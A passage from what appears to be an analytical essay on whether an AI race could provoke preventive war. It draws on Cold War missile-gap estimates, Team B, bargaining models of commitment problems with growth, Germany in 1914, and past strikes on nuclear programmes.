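| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The low end of the forecast was based on the output of one missile factory and the high end on the output of two. In February 1960 the agencies had not identified any ICBM launch sites. They had a hint that the programme was slower than they had feared, since an expert panel had expected 30 to 40 test launches by the summer of 1959 and the Soviets had made only 25. But the agencies didn't know that Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their bulky first ICBMs and wait for a better model. Because the Soviets were still testing the first model, analysts assumed that they meant to deploy it widely.

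Estimating what the Soviets would do, rather than what they could do, didn't help much when the agencies knew so little about Soviet intentions. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the agencies had just made this change, but their forecast for mid-1961 was still 35 to 50 times too high.

Satellite photographs settled most of the argument in 1961. That September, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the agencies' estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented and put the figure at about 50. The Arms Control Association points out that the Air Force benefited as an institution from high estimates of the Soviet threat.

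### How insurance alarms the other side

Robert McNamara became Defense Secretary in January 1961 and recalled in a later interview that within weeks he had concluded that the United States was ahead. In December 1962 he still advised President Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces and "double it and buy it", which he called money well spent, according to a transcript that Michael Krepon reproduces in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014).

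In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case", in which US forces must first survive a surprise attack. He used this assumption to justify having many more weapons than a retaliatory strike would need. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines. McNamara said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of these, if they reached the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its people and half its industry. He doubted that the Soviet Union was seriously seeking the ability to disarm the United States, but called the question irrelevant in a sense, because the United States would maintain its forces whatever the Soviets intended.

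In another passage of the speech, which Krepon quotes, McNamara said that each side's actions, or even its "realistically potential actions", trigger reactions from the other, and that this drives the arms race. A Soviet planner who followed McNamara's rule would have had to prepare for the worst that 2,200 weapons could do. McNamara nonetheless endorsed a limited missile defence in the same speech, supposedly against China.

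The earlier calculation ignored the rival's reaction. If the heavy defence frightens the rival into a much larger AI programme, and this raises the chance of a decisive advantage from 5% to more than 20%, the heavy defence has a higher average loss than the modest one. Garthoff thinks American estimators rarely considered that Soviet forces might be partly a response to American ones, because they saw Soviet aims as mainly offensive.

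The record fits McNamara's account fairly well. By Garthoff's count, the United States added 1,060 strategic missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 over the next five years. Sceptics such as Harold Brown, a later Defense Secretary, replied that the Soviets built up whether the United States built up or slowed down. But the United States did not really slow down when it stopped adding missiles in 1967, because it began fitting several warheads to each one. In 1980 it still had 9,200 warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000.

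Cases where Americans judged Soviet intentions too generously are better evidence for planning on capabilities. In 1962, US intelligence agencies agreed that the Soviet Union probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. In 1964, they doubted that it would try to match the number of American missiles and bombers, and forecast that it would have 400 to 700 ICBMs by mid-1970. The actual number was 1,371. Garthoff finds the mistake hard to understand, because the United States was itself building more than 1,000 ICBMs for what it regarded as deterrence.

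### Team B

By the mid-1970s American agencies could count Soviet missiles quite accurately, but they disagreed about what the missiles were for. In 1976 George Bush, then head of the CIA, let a panel of outside critics, Team B, see the same secret data as the official estimators and write a competing assessment.

Team B accused the official estimators of "mirror-imaging", or expecting Soviet leaders to behave as Americans would in their place. Its report, which the U.S. Department of State later published as *Intelligence Report of Team B*, argued that Soviet leaders sought superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It also warned of a threat that might peak as early as 1980 to 1983.

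Team B went further than planning on capabilities, because it also assumed the worst about Soviet intentions and interpreted Soviet forces in that light. American intelligence had found no sign that the Soviet Union was developing a way to detect submarines without using sound, and according to Garthoff, Team B considered even this lack of evidence ominous. Team B also predicted that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but it had 235.

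Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms proved wrong. A Senate committee that examined the episode was more favourable to the idea of outside review and thought some of the technical criticisms were valid, but it noted that the panel on Soviet objectives represented only one segment of opinion. The official estimators did some mirror-imaging, as their forecasts in the 1960s show, but Team B mistakenly treated this as a reason to believe the most alarming alternative.

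### What leaders and intelligence services look at

People in the same government may also judge a rival's intentions from different signs. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

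Yarhi-Milo tested two common theories, one that observers judge a rival's intentions from its costly actions, the other that they judge them from changes in its forces. Her evidence fitted a third theory better. Leaders tend to rely on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders, and on what they already believe. Intelligence services rely on military inventories, because they spend much of their time counting weapons and become expert in them. She does not try to establish whose judgements were correct.

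Her theory implies that a hawkish leader may dismiss even a costly signal of restraint as a trick, or as a sign of economic trouble at home. Intelligence services may also misread a rival's AI, because the nearest thing they have to an inventory of it is a count of chips and data centres, most of which could be doing civilian work. An analyst who infers intentions from capabilities could easily mistake ordinary economic growth for preparation for war.

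### A threat with no agreed upper limit

The missile estimates were badly wrong, but the errors were limited because a factory could make only so many missiles and engineers on both sides understood roughly what a missile could do. Planners have much less to limit their errors when they estimate the power of a rival's AI.

Even developers do not fully understand their own AI systems. Miles Brundage, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that researchers struggle to understand how these systems work internally, and that outside testing before a model's release often lasts only days or weeks, whereas companies used to hold some models back for many months. A foreign government usually knows less than the developer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps notes in her chapter that progress in AI lies in data, private code and computer clusters, so outsiders have no equivalent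 of a missile count by which to judge it.

Experts also disagree about how much AI will soon be able to do. In 2025 Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. In the same collection, Kreps assumed that full artificial general intelligence was 15 to 30 years away. A planner who had to prepare for the worse case would use Brundage's forecast. Brundage also thinks leading companies are far from able to stop skilled state hackers from stealing their models, so a cautious planner might assume that a rival already has whatever the leader has.

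McNamara's rule referred to the worst *plausible* case. That limit matters because if planners may assume that a rival's AI has any power at all, even the mind control that Fearon mentioned, no defence is good enough, no agreement is safe, and they have no way to compare policies.

Planners can keep such fears in proportion by counting how many separate things have to go wrong. An American memorandum in the State Department's published records examined a nuclear war plan that made six unfavourable assumptions at once, including that Soviet forces would be larger than expected and American ones less reliable. It called the combination "a quite unlikely constellation". If each assumption had an even chance of being true and they were independent, all six would be true only one time in 64.

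This method is less reassuring for AI. A planner might fear that a rival has hidden its progress and can find submarines, shut down command systems and build interceptors cheaply. If these fears are independent, they are unlikely to all come true. But a breakthrough in automated research could bring several of these abilities at once. In the extreme case, if six such fears depended entirely on one breakthrough with a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all six coming true would also be 50%.

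Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, accept that nobody can know how AI will develop, but urge American leaders to prepare for severe crises. Leaders can prepare without an arms race. In the earlier example, a plan that limited the damage from a rival's success without making the rival more afraid would avoid most of the cost of the heavy defence.

### Would faster progress be safer?

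Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close a rival is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's forces and had repeated crises. She would therefore prefer rapid progress that other governments can observe to slow progress in secret. She also hopes that advanced AI could simulate how a crisis might unfold, to help leaders avoid misreading each other.

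Her argument requires progress to be visible as well as fast. She assumes that governments can see test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability, but admits that a state that reveals these could lose out to one that does not. She thinks the Trump administration's AI Action Plan could help because it supports openly available models. However, the plan's title begins *Winning the Race*, which is unlikely to reassure a Chinese planner.

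The missile gap supports what Kreps says about visibility, since the fear faded when satellites photographed the launch sites. It gives less support to the argument about speed, because American agencies had about four years to discover their mistake before it could do the most harm. If a rival's AI could go from harmless to decisive in months, a government might act on a false estimate before anyone corrected it. Brundage thinks speed is itself a danger, since competitors cut corners on safety. Seeing a capability clearly also does not settle its purpose, as Team B and the official estimators could both see the missiles but disagreed about what they were for.

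### Does a rival's wealth reassure planners?

Cold War estimates suggest that planners are more likely to treat a rich rival's wealth as war potential, meaning the forces it could build if it chose to, than to be reassured that the rival has less to fight for. Forecasts of Soviet missile forces began with factory output. Allen Dulles, then head of the CIA, told senators in 1960 that the Soviet Union could deploy the forecast missiles without much harm to its other military or civilian plans.

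Scarcity was one of the few things that limited the threat the estimates predicted. Parkinson and Potter recount that in another estimate, approved in February 1960, the agencies judged that uncertainty, risk and high economic cost would stop the Soviets from building a force that could win a nuclear war without unacceptable damage. Planners facing a rival a hundred times richer could no longer assume that cost would stop it from building such a force.

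Team B saw no evidence that Soviet leaders wanted to cut the military budget to raise living standards. But according to Garthoff, the Soviets had just cut the rate of military spending and would not increase it for nine years.

A rival can look more threatening as it gets richer even if it buys no more weapons. Suppose it has an output of 100, spends 3 on its forces and could switch another 20% of its output to weapons within a year. A planner who counts what the rival could spend will count 23. If the rival's output grows to 1,000 and it still spends 3, its military spending has fallen from 3% to 0.3% of output, but the planner now counts 203. This increase matters less if the planner's own state has grown as much and can switch just as fast. But equal wealth does little to reassure the planner if the rival needs a month to switch and the planner's state needs a year.

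A government rich enough to buy arms with little sacrifice also has less reason to ask whether an alarming estimate is right.

Economic growth can also become a source of dispute. Yarhi-Milo quotes Chinese officials from about 2012, before the present AI race, who regarded American policies as a "sophisticated ploy to frustrate China's growth". An American planner who thinks China's growth adds to its capacity for war has a reason to want that growth to slow, which gives Chinese officials grounds for their suspicion.

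## Does a richer future make preventive war more or less attractive?

A government that expects to fall behind can fight now, while it still has a reasonable chance of winning, or accept a weaker position later. Economic growth will make even a weak state richer, but it also increases what the winner of a war would gain.

### Why a rising state can't promise restraint

As in Skaperdas's model, two states that agree on their chances in a costly war should settle instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) gives the commitment problem as one reason rational leaders sometimes fight anyway.

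Suppose two states each have a 50% chance of winning a war today, but one of them will have an 80% chance in a few years. The rising state would like to promise that it won't exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know nothing will make the rising state keep its promise once it is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while its chance is still 50%.

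In this account the states understand each other's motives perfectly, so the signals of good intent that Kydd studied would not help. Fearon also argues that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be invaded. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but control of the region's oil would have given it a great deal of bargaining power.

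Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large a shift in power has to be to cause preventive war. The rising state can offer everything it has today, but for the future it can credibly offer only what would be left after it took as much as it could win by force. If war destroys a fraction k of everything and both states care a lot about the future, the declining state is sure to attack when Δ(1−k) > k, where Δ is the fall in its chance of winning. With k = 0.3, its chance has to fall by more than about 43 percentage points.

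The same reasoning applies to pre-emptive war. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the opportunity to strike first, which Powell treats as an immediate power shift. If war destroys 30% of everything, negotiation is sure to fail when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 43 percentage points.

A concession can also shift power if it gives up a source of strength, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. Fearon had shown in a separate model that such concessions need not lead to war if each one changes the balance only slightly. Powell found that a single concession makes war certain only if it shifts the balance by a large amount, which is again about 43 points with 30% destruction.

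### Adding growth to the model

Powell's model divides the same output in every period. The following illustration adds growth to it.

Two states together produce 1 unit of output today and later output with a total discounted value of G. War destroys a fraction k of all output, now and later, and the winner keeps the rest. The declining state would win a war now with probability p and a later one with probability q. If the peace lasts, each state later gets what it could expect from fighting then, plus half of what the two save together by not fighting. The declining state's share of later output is then q(1−k) + k/2.

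By attacking now, the declining state can expect p(1−k)(1+G). If it keeps the peace, it gets at most 1 + G[q(1−k) + k/2], because the most the rising state can hand over today is the whole unit. The declining state therefore attacks if

G[(1−k)(p−q) − k/2] > 1 − p(1−k).

The expression in square brackets compares the share of the future that the declining state can expect from war with its share in peace. If it is positive, enough growth will eventually lead to war. If it is negative, growth makes peace more attractive.

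Let p = 0.5 and q = 0.2. If war destroys 30% of everything, the declining state expects 35% of later output from attacking and 29% from peace. Once G exceeds about 11, that six-point difference outweighs the most the rising state can offer today, so the declining state attacks. If war destroys 40%, the declining state expects only 30% from attacking and 32% from peace, so no amount of growth leads to war.

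With these chances of winning, the dividing line is 37.5% destruction. The line would be about 17% if the declining state's chance of winning fell by only 10 points, and 50% if it fell by 50 points. Whether growth encourages war therefore depends on how large the power shift is compared with how destructive the war would be.

The effect of a richer future also depends on which state benefits from avoiding war. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and keeps all of what the two states save by not fighting, while in Powell's version the declining state keeps it. The table shows how large G has to be before the declining state attacks.

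| Who keeps the savings from peace | War destroys 20% | War destroys 30% | War destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The rising state** | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| **Both, equally** | 4.3 | 10.8 | Never attacks |
| **The declining state** | 15 | Never attacks | Never attacks |

These figures all assume that the rising state gives up its entire output today to buy peace, which is hard to imagine. If the declining state keeps only half of today's output, the threshold in the middle cell falls from 10.8 to 2.5.

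The timing of abundance matters because G measures later output relative to today's. If abundance arrives before the power shift, the rising state has more to offer as well as more to gain, and the calculation doesn't change. If it arrives with or after the shift, G rises. AI that brings wealth and military strength at the same time would therefore raise G.

### A small but safe share

The model has so far left out diminishing returns to wealth, which make it much easier for Fearon's declining state to accept the bad peace it fears.

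Suppose the states will have 1,000 units to divide later, ignoring today's output, and a state's welfare is the logarithm of what it has. War again destroys 30%, and the declining state would have an even chance of winning if it fought now. Subjugation scores 0, the same as having one unit. The expected score from war is half of ln 700, or 3.28. A safe 20% share scores ln 200, or 5.30, so peace is better. Any safe share above 2.6% beats war, whereas without diminishing returns the state would need more than 35% to prefer peace.

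But the state may not be sure of keeping its share. If its rival has a chance s of subjugating it in peacetime, the score for peace is (1−s) × 5.30, which falls below 3.28 when s is more than about 38%.

| Later output to divide | Safe share that is as good as war | Chance of subjugation at which a state with a 20% share attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Attacks even if its share is safe |
| 100 | 8.4% | 29% |
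| 1,000 | 2.6% | 38% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 45% |

As output grows, the last column approaches 50%, which is the state's chance of losing a war now. The division of wealth then hardly matters, and the state compares its chance of surviving in peace with its chance of surviving a war. Making subjugation worse has a similar effect. If subjugation scored −10 instead of 0, the threshold with 1,000 units would be 46%.

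In this version, abundance makes preventive war much less attractive, because a richer state will tolerate a larger risk of subjugation before it attacks. But a state that thinks peace is more likely than war to end in its subjugation will attack however rich it is.

A 38% risk of subjugation is very high by the standards of ordinary diplomacy, but governments might believe they face one if a rival is gaining a decisive lead in AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that American adversaries could see a decisive American lead as a threat to their countries' survival, and might then accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online forum post, applies Fearon's theory to the same period and emphasizes commitment problems.

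Patell and Guest also argue that the fear may be weaker in practice, because an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. If the adversary thought each of these was 70% likely, given the ones before it, it would put the risk of subjugation at 34%, just below the threshold in the example. At 80% each, the risk would be 51%, above the threshold at any level of wealth. Fairly small changes in an intelligence estimate could therefore matter more than a very large change in output.

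### What other models find

In repeated dealings, people usually cooperate more when they care more about the future, because if they cheat today, others won't cooperate with them later. Fearon notes that this doesn't hold when cheating may permanently eliminate the victim, since the victim then can't retaliate.

Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas showed in 2000 that war can become more likely when the future matters more. Victory today improves the winner's position in all later contests, so those who care more about those contests value it more. McBride and Skaperdas (2009) tested a theory of this kind in a laboratory and found that people chose risky conflict more often as the future became more important. The experiment varied how much the future mattered rather than how rich the players would be, but either change increases G.

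Powell argues that states may also fight because continually arming to deter a rival can cost more than trying to eliminate it. Suppose two equal states could disarm for good once one had defeated the other. If welfare rises in proportion to wealth, war is better on average when they spend a larger share of output on arms than war would destroy. The world now spends 2.5%, and at that level even a fairly limited war would leave them worse off on average. In the earlier example of satiated states, arms spending reached 64% of output after hundredfold growth, but states with so little use for extra wealth would also have less reason to gamble on a war to gain it.

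Civil wars tend to break out in poor countries and in bad times, which is some evidence against the idea that a larger prize means more fighting. In standard bargaining models, as Padró i Miquel and Chassang point out in *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, a bigger prize increases the incentive to fight. A common explanation for the link with poverty is that poor people give up less by fighting.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2009), in *Economic shocks and civil war*, found that this explanation works for temporary slumps but not for lasting poverty. People in a country that is always poor give up less by fighting, but they also have less to win. A temporary slump reduces what people give up by fighting now without reducing the long-term prize by as much. They also found that mutual fear makes the effect of a slump worse when each side has only imperfect private information about the economy.

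Preventive war between states follows a similar pattern in the growth model. Cutting both today's and later output to a tenth leaves G unchanged. But if a slump halves only today's output, the declining state in the main example attacks when later output exceeds 5.4 units, instead of 10.8. This suggests that the risk of preventive war would be greatest during a painful transition, when AI disrupts the present economy while everyone expects a far richer one to follow.

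The strongest evidence on the other side comes from comparing countries. *Vote or fight* reports that fighting is markedly less likely in countries closer to the global productivity frontier, meaning those with output per person closer to the leading economy's. It attributes this to the relative benefits and drawbacks of fighting and voting, since fighting causes battle damage that voting avoids. This gives the abundance argument some support, but the study compares fighting with voting, and rival states have no election to decide which of them will dominate. Its measure is also relative, so making every country a hundred times richer would bring none of them closer to the frontier.

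### Germany in 1914

Germany's experience before the First World War suggests that expecting to be rich is not enough to prevent preventive war. Germany was a prosperous industrial power, but its leaders feared the growth of Russia and were not content to wait. Russia was poorer but had a much larger population, and it was industrialising, enlarging its army and building railways towards its western border.

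The historian A.J.P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest. German documents give this view some support. On 18 July 1914 the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to his ambassador in London that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by weight of numbers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but that Germany must not shrink from a fight if one came. According to Jagow's later account, the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had urged him that spring to bring about a war before Russia finished arming.

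Other historians put more weight on ambition or domestic politics. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that German leaders used the crisis to pursue dominance in Europe, which would make them greedy as well as afraid. Niall Ferguson has argued that Germany could have afforded a larger army, but its political system could not raise the taxes. If he is right, German decline was partly a failure to turn wealth into military power, and greater wealth might not have reversed it.

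Fearon himself uses the crisis mainly to show how leaders miscalculate. In the same message of 18 July, Jagow predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". When Russia's foreign minister warned three days later that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, German leaders discounted the warning because they knew Russia had reason to bluff. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hid how strongly he was backing Austria so that Germany wouldn't look like the aggressor. As a result, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until about 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

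If German leaders had known that Britain and Russia would fight, they might have avoided the war even though Russia was still growing. But the two explanations are compatible, since fear of Russia helps explain why German leaders were willing to risk war and miscalculation helps explain why they underestimated the risk. Pre-emption seems to have mattered less at the start. Fearon notes that leaders did not worry about the advantage of striking first until quite late in the crisis, and that they had lived at peace with the same weapons before July.

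Leaders' beliefs about how much a war would destroy may have mattered too. Konrad Jarausch called his study of Bethmann Hollweg's decisions *The Illusion of Limited War*. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a declining state attacks once G exceeds 2.5 if it expects war to destroy 10% of everything, but never attacks if it expects war to destroy 40%. A rich future can therefore make war more attractive to a government that underestimates the damage, even if it would make war less attractive to the same government with an accurate estimate.

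Prosperity did not remove German leaders' fear of being overtaken in 1914. But nobody then expected to become a hundred times richer, so the case can't show whether that expectation would have made them more cautious.

### The speed of the shift

A fast shift leaves the rising state little time to compensate its rival. Suppose output is constant and states discount the future by 5% a year. If power shifts after one year, output after the shift is worth 20 times the output before it. This ratio is above the threshold of 10.8, so the declining state attacks even without growth. If the shift comes after ten years, the ratio is only 1.6, and the declining state does not attack. But if output also rises tenfold when the shift comes, the ratio becomes 16, and the declining state attacks.

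Doubt about whether power will shift makes preventive war less attractive. In the main example, with 30% destruction, the declining state would attack only if it were more than 71% sure that its chance of winning would fall, however large G is. This complicates Kreps's argument that governments would be safer if they could see each other's AI progress. A closer look would make them safer if it showed that a feared advantage was not coming, but not if it confirmed that one was. Powell makes a related point about 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about what Hitler wanted.

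### Whether a later share is credible

A rising state would leave its rival a share of later output because another war would bring losses. A decisive strategic advantage could remove that reason. If the declining state will eventually have no chance of winning, and the rising state will be able to subdue it without losses, the declining state can expect no share of later output. In the version of the model without diminishing returns, the declining state then attacks once G exceeds 19, even if war now would destroy 90% of everything.

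No sensible government would treat the ruin of nine-tenths of its world as so minor, but the calculation shows that the peaceful results depend heavily on the stronger side still losing a lot in a war. Growth also weakens financial guarantees. Patell and Guest note that sums that are very large today might seem trivial after massive growth. A bond equal to all of today's output would be worth only 0.1% of output in an economy a thousand times larger.

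### Wars that ruin the winner

A declining state has far less to gain from attacking early if nuclear retaliation could destroy it too. In the logarithmic example with 1,000 units, suppose a war now would leave it only a 10% chance of surviving and winning, instead of 50%. It would then keep the peace unless its risk of subjugation exceeded about 88%, up from 38%. Making the world another thousand times richer raised that threshold only to 45%. Protecting both sides' second-strike forces could therefore do more to discourage preventive war than increasing the wealth they have to share.

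The model also assumes that victory lasts forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that theories based on the commitment problem are incomplete explanations of war because they don't show how fighting would solve the problem unless it destroys one of the states. Otherwise, a defeated rival might recover and start to rise again.

Suppose victory gives the declining state all the surviving output until its rival recovers, and the declining state's share then drops back to the 29% it would have had in peace. With 30% destruction and a very large G, war is worthwhile only if the period before the rival recovers covers about three-quarters of all later output by value. If most of the wealth from AI comes decades from now, delaying a rival by a few years would cover far less than that, although a limited strike would also destroy much less than 30%.

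## What do past attacks on weapons programmes show?

Nearly all limited strikes on rivals' weapons programmes have targeted nuclear programmes. Since 1942, states have bombed or sabotaged nuclear facilities in Norway, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and have considered many other attacks that they did not carry out.

### Which programmes draw attacks

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is a statistical study of when states attack other states' nuclear programmes. It covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which one state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Consideration counted as serious only if it reached the top of a government, for example if a leader approved a raid that never took place or asked another state to help with one.

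States were more likely to attack a weapons programme, or seriously consider it, when they had fought the target before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. Fuhrmann and Kreps's estimate for past violence is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), where zero would mean no link. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the link is clear but its strength is uncertain. In 2020 another team got the same figure from the original data and code, which rules out a slip in the calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

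In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann compares Iraq with Algeria. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Israel bombed its reactor. Algeria may also have wanted nuclear weapons, and it was one of the last states to consider normal relations with Israel. But Algeria and Israel had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants.

More surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor the fear of international condemnation seems to deter attacks, although governments have often given these reasons for holding back. This may be because the study counts serious consideration of an attack along with actual attacks, and so misses much of how a government that wants to strike decides whether to risk it. Individual cases are better evidence about that decision.

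### Attacks that states considered but did not make

In June 1946 President Truman wrote himself a note about getting plenty of atomic bombs and dropping "one on Stalin". But the United States did not attack to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) reviews the explanations. The historian Marc Trachtenberg and others stress the military obstacles. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home, the Soviet army could have retaliated in Europe, and there were too few American bombs for the number of Soviet targets. The United States also knew too little about the Soviet programme to strike only that. Other scholars think that American leaders expected the public to reject an unprovoked attack that would kill millions of civilians.

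Bas and Coe think American leaders also believed they had plenty of time. Intelligence agencies expected the first Soviet test by about 1953 and thought one before 1951 very unlikely, but it came in 1949. The United States took only two years to rearm once it started in 1950, so it could have prepared for war in the late 1940s if it had thought this urgent.

In Bas and Coe's model, the pressure to attack depends on the size of the expected power shift and on how likely it is to come soon. Suppose a Soviet bomb would cut the American chance of victory by 40 percentage points. The expected loss from waiting a year is then 2 points if the bomb has a 5% chance of arriving in that time, and 20 points if it has a 50% chance. A government can therefore sensibly put off a war it would be willing to fight later, and then find that it has waited too long. Bas and Coe accept that they can't tell from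 the model whether the losses from fighting would have been enough to stop the United States anyway.

Some prominent Americans kept calling for a strike on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. The Soviet arsenal was still small, but by then an attack could have brought nuclear retaliation.

President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in October 1964. According to Fuhrmann, who draws on the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In 1963 Kennedy sounded out Moscow about acting against China and got no encouragement. American officials decided against an attack because they thought the military consequences would be too serious. Some also doubted that a small Chinese arsenal would change the balance of power enough to justify the risk.

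Six years later, in 1969, the roles were reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, and Soviet leaders seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react, and the United States made clear that it disapproved. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met that September, and border talks followed. It is hard to say why the Soviet Union didn't attack. American disapproval, China's few nuclear weapons and the prospect of a long war with a huge country may all have mattered, and the threat may have been partly a bluff to make China negotiate.

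In 1994 the United States came close to attacking North Korea. William Perry, then Defense Secretary, later wrote that his government was "prepared to risk a war" to stop the nuclear programme. An attack would probably have needed help from South Korea, whose capital is within range of North Korean artillery. The crisis ended when North Korea agreed to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for civilian reactors. The deal didn't last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

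Governments that wanted to attack often looked for a partner first. In the 1980s, India and Israel discussed a joint raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant, and Indira Gandhi approved an attack before her government called it off. India held back partly because it feared condemnation. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant, but the United States refused. A partner can share the blame as well as the work, so these approaches suggest that leaders cared about the political consequences of a strike, whatever the statistics show.

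### What the strikes achieved

The table lists the main attacks from Fuhrmann's survey.

| Date | Attacker and target | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Allies, heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | War | A commando raid failed, bombing cost a few months, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying the heavy water |
| 1980 | Iran, Iraq's Osirak reactor | War | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel, Osirak | Surprise raid | Reactor destroyed |
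| From 1984 | Iraq, Iran's unfinished Bushehr power plant | War | Several raids, varying damage |
| 1991 | United States, Iraqi nuclear sites | War | Heavy damage, but some sites escaped because the United States did not know of them |
| 1993 | United States, Iraqi enrichment plant | Punishment for obstructing inspectors | One method of enrichment set back significantly |
| 1998 | United States and Britain, Iraqi weapons sites | Limited air campaign | Apparently only one nuclear-related site hit |
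| 2007 | Israel, Syria's al Kibar reactor | Surprise raid | Heavy damage before the reactor could start |

Peacetime attacks have usually delayed weapons programmes modestly. Wartime attacks have had less effect, because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The most effective strikes came long before the target country was close to having a bomb, which is also when strikes are hardest to justify legally.

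The Osirak raid is the best-known case, and its effects are still disputed. Dick Cheney, Defense Secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier. But Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on Iraqi sources, finds that Iraq had no covert nuclear weapons programme before the raid and started one because of it. The raid also forced Iraq onto a slower, more difficult technical route, but by 1991 the country was nearly able to build a bomb.

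A strike can thus make a rival slower but more determined. Suppose a state left alone has a 30% chance of seeking a bomb and would need five years to build one. After a raid, it is certain to seek one but needs ten years. The raid cuts the chance that the state has a bomb from 30% to zero between the fifth year and the tenth, but raises it from 30% to 100% after that. Whether the attacker gains depends on how it uses the extra time. In Iraq's case, defeat in the war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed stopped the programme before it produced a bomb.

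International Security's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security, especially when the target already has advanced nuclear skills.

Syria's reactor was an easier target, since it had not started running and Syria had no other main facility. Israel first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. He thought the mission would be simple but refused because he expected "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or a public justification. Israel then bombed the reactor alone, and few leaders condemned the raid.

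States have also used quieter methods, such as sabotaging equipment and targeting scientists. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has formally admitted it. Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium, so the worm probably caused only a modest delay. A data set described by Georgia Tech records at least four countries capturing, threatening, injuring or killing scientists from nine national nuclear programmes.

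Iran was a much harder target for an air attack than Iraq or Syria. Fuhrmann had earlier listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy. If each attack independently had a 90% chance of success, all six would succeed only 53% of the time.

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined with its own strikes. The Israeli strikes came a day after the end of President Trump's 60-day deadline for a new nuclear agreement, according to *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*, an analysis from the BESA Center, an Israeli research institute. Neither Iraq nor Syria had hit back after Israel's earlier raids. Iran retaliated on a large scale but with little effect, and its targets included Israel's nuclear centre at Dimona.

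Bombs can wreck enrichment plants, but after the strikes on Iran, international inspectors could no longer confirm where the country's highly enriched uranium was. The BESA Center's reference to the "destruction" of Iran's nuclear capacities therefore goes further than the evidence allows. The strikes also did not end the conflict, and the United States and Iran were at war again in 2026.

### Why states attack programmes that do not exist

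The Iraq war of 2003 began with a fear of weapons that Iraq did not have. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, explain how rational states can make such a mistake. They argue that most large and rapid power shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons rather than from ordinary economic growth. If rivals can see that decision, the threat of a preventive attack deters it and peace holds. If they can't, a state may be tempted to build the weapon in secret, and rivals who know this may attack without firm evidence.

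Suppose, for illustration, that a secret weapon costs a state 1 to build and is worth 10 if finished. If a rival detects the programme, it attacks and the state loses 20. Building is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 30%. Above that, the state doesn't build, so the rival needn't worry when it finds nothing.

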